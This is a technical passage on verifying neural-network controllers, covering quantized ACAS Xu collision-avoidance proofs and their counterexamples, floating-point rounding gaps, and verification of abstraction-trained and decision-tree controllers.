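| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Control steps | Final separation (ft) |
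|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn starts as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 59 | 309 |
| Ownship turns back into the intruder's path | 114 | 1,100 | 62 | 254 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 76 | 498.5 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 158 | 471 |

In the first encounter, the ownship is probably too slow to escape once the intruder comes within range, and Bak and Tran suggest training the networks for greater distances. The second is more troubling, because the ownship had already cleared the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn. Developers often evaluate collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without them. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

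In the slow-intruder encounter, the intruder is almost directly behind the ownship. At step 141 the angle to it is −179.3 degrees, and one second later it is 179.4 degrees. The direction changes by only about 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, which the ownship holds for the remaining 16 seconds.

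Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. The timing supports this explanation, but the angle also wraps around in each of the other three traces, where the advisory doesn't change. A replay that continued the left turn from step 142 would be a better test. Inputs such as the sine and cosine of the angle would avoid the jump.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and refined the grid to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. With these changes, the search proved the quantized system safe for intruders of any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million parts of the collision set in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per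 second, and refinement led to the collision at 964 feet per second.

They also tested the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used for HorizontalCAS. Their method proved the quantized ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, or at most about two processor hours, compared with 227 processor hours for HorizontalCAS. The ACAS Xu networks are larger, but the comparison is not quite fair because the HorizontalCAS proof covers networks that receive unrounded states, which makes safety harder to prove.

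### Comparison with random simulation

Julian and colleagues originally tested the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with aircraft at the same altitude, and 100 more with aircraft approaching the same altitude. They used perfect sensors and drew the initial states uniformly from the operating range.

At the same altitude, a batch of simulations found 17 collisions on average. Almost all involved a very fast intruder and a slow ownship. The slowest intruder in these collisions flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with one flying at 390. The fastest ownship in the simulated collisions flew at 452 feet per second, compared with 882 in the backward search.

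When the aircraft were approaching the same altitude, 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. A single batch of the original size would probably have shown no collisions. These figures are not accident rates, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the operating range.

### Remaining gaps in the proof

The proof covers an aircraft that actually rounds its state before running the network. Adding this step to the aircraft's software is easy, but it changes the advice in some states, so the new controller needs its own performance tests.

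Checking for collisions once per second leaves a larger gap here than in HorizontalCAS. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet per second, so halfway between two checks they can be 1,200 feet closer than at either check. Searching backwards from separations below 1,700 feet instead of 500 would close the gap, but it might make the proof fail. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets by established methods for continuous time, which would probably enlarge them less.

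The verifier can also make rounding errors. Bak and Tran point out that their method avoids the numerical errors of network verifiers because it only executes networks. But the method still computes matrix exponentials to move the sets and solves linear programs to find the cells that overlap them. If rounding makes a set slightly too small, or the solver misses a thin overlap because of its tolerance, the algorithm can miss a cell and every path through it. Enlarging each set by a proven error bound before listing its cells would prevent this.

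Another gap arises at the cell edges. Near-ties between scores no longer cause uncertainty after quantization, because each cell's action is already recorded, but the aircraft must now compute which cell it is in. Its computed position may be wrong by up to a sixteenth of a foot, as in the earlier example with distant coordinates. The verifier may then place a state just inside one cell while the aircraft places it in the next, where the recorded action may be a turn in the opposite direction.

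A program can also compute the wrong cell number. In double precision, dividing 0.3 by 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996, so a program that rounds down puts 0.3 in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 instead of the next one. A grid spacing that is a power of two, such as 256 feet, avoids this error because dividing by a power of two is normally exact.

To cover errors in the state, the analyst can widen each cell by the error bound so that neighbouring cells overlap, and allow either cell's action in the overlap. With cells 250 feet wide and an error of a sixteenth of a foot, the overlaps take up 0.05% of each position coordinate. This is easier than widening an action boundary of the original network, because the analyst knows exactly where the cell edges are.

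### Replaying counterexamples

A path found by the backward search shows that the quantized system can collide with the intruder, but the original controller may choose a different action in one of the states along the path and avoid the collision. Bak and Tran check this by simulating the original system from an initial state well inside the set that the search returned.

The replay has to use the same arithmetic as the deployed system. The encounter with the slow intruder involves 158 decisions, and rounding could change any decision where two scores nearly tie. Bak and Tran published the initial states to many digits, which makes the replays easier to repeat, but they do not name the software that ran the networks. The collision with the fast ownship needs particular care because the final separation is only 1.5 feet below the limit.

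An analyst can make a counterexample more convincing by checking that the action margin at every step exceeds $4e$, the condition given earlier for two computers to choose the same action. A replay without a collision proves much less, because it tests only one initial state in the set.

### Training a controller on cells

Rounding the inputs of a trained network can make its control less accurate, but training the network with the rounding in place can reduce this loss. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) inserts a layer that replaces each state with the lower and upper edges of its cell. All states in a cell therefore produce the same command, even if the network can output any real number. The layer's weights stay fixed while an ordinary training algorithm adjusts the rest.

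Their tool, BBReach, works forwards. It cuts each box of states along the cell edges, runs the network once per piece, and uses Taylor models to bound the plant's motion under that constant command. To limit the number of boxes, it joins nearly aligned neighbours, which adds some error. Its soundness theorem also covers the time between control steps. On seven tasks with two to six state variables, the controllers earned rewards close to those of ordinary networks and took at most eight seconds longer to train.

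A constant command needs small cells where the best command changes quickly. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, let the command vary linearly within each cell instead. For two state variables it is

$$a = b + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2,$$

where the network chooses $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the cell as a whole. After training, their tool LinCon runs the network once per cell to read off the coefficients, and the later analysis no longer involves the network. The table shows how many cells each type of controller needed to reach the same target reward.

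| Task | State variables | Cells, constant commands | Cells, linear commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

LinCon verified all 26 controllers in the study. Polar, which approximates networks with Taylor models, verified 20 of the corresponding ordinary networks, and Verisig 2.0 verified nine. In the most extreme case, LinCon took 3.3 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443. For the quadrotor, LinCon computed 15 control steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other two tools had completed only two steps after two hours.

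These figures compare different controllers, since Tian and colleagues trained a separate one for each method. They also reflect the tasks as much as the tools. A controller with one cell is a single linear function, so the quadrotor did not need a neural network to reach the target reward. It is therefore worth trying a simple controller before verifying a complicated one.

The commands can still jump at the cell edges, but the jumps may be small. In one published controller, four cells meet at the origin, and their commands there differ by at most 0.13. Putting a state in the wrong cell therefore does much less harm than choosing the wrong turn in ACAS Xu. When Tian and colleagues added random noise to the states, the rewards of these controllers fell about as much as those of ordinary networks.

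### Decision trees

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cart's speed is below 0.5, that ends in an action. If each question involves only one state variable, the tree divides the state space into boxes with one action each. These boxes can be large where the action stays the same and small where it changes, unlike the cells of a uniform grid.

An engineer can train a decision tree to imitate a neural network, as in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), but a proof then covers only the tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) instead rewrites the network as an equivalent tree. This avoids imitation error, but the tree may do its arithmetic in a different order and so round differently near an action boundary.

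*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to improve tree controllers. It represents the reachable states as boxes, cuts the boxes exactly along the tree's boundaries, and bounds the motion of each piece. If a piece may become unsafe, *VESPA* traces the piece back several control steps and starts half of the next training episodes from the states found there. It then verifies the retrained tree.

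For the cart-pole task, in which a cart must balance a pole, this raised the average number of control steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Training for the same number of rounds without the traced-back states raised it to at least 85.2. The improvement lowered the average reward from 496 to 423 out of 500. No tree was proved safe for the intended 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

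The method worked better on a version of the mountain car task with continuous commands. None of the 12 original trees was safe, but in 53 of 60 runs, retraining produced a tree that provably brings the car to the goal from every starting position within 200 steps. Without the traced-back states, 46 runs succeeded. The average reward rose from 84 to 92.

König and colleagues also tested whether a high reward indicates safety. They chose six cart-pole controllers with almost perfect rewards, three of them imitations of neural networks, and could not prove any safe for 200 steps. They could prove one safe for only 27 steps. Another failed in 12 of 100 million simulated starts, a rate that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. They could prove all six safe for ten steps, the length used in the 2018 study.

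Over-approximation probably explains some of the missing proofs. In each cart-pole step, the computed boxes were typically at most 0.02% too wide, but a box that extends slightly past a boundary in the tree gains an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate. The effect was small in the mountain car task, where 98.6% of the unproved starting regions contained a real failure.

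Rounding affected the trees as well. When König and colleagues removed redundant questions from some of them, which should not change any action, the number of steps proved safe changed slightly. They attribute this to rounding errors near the boundaries.
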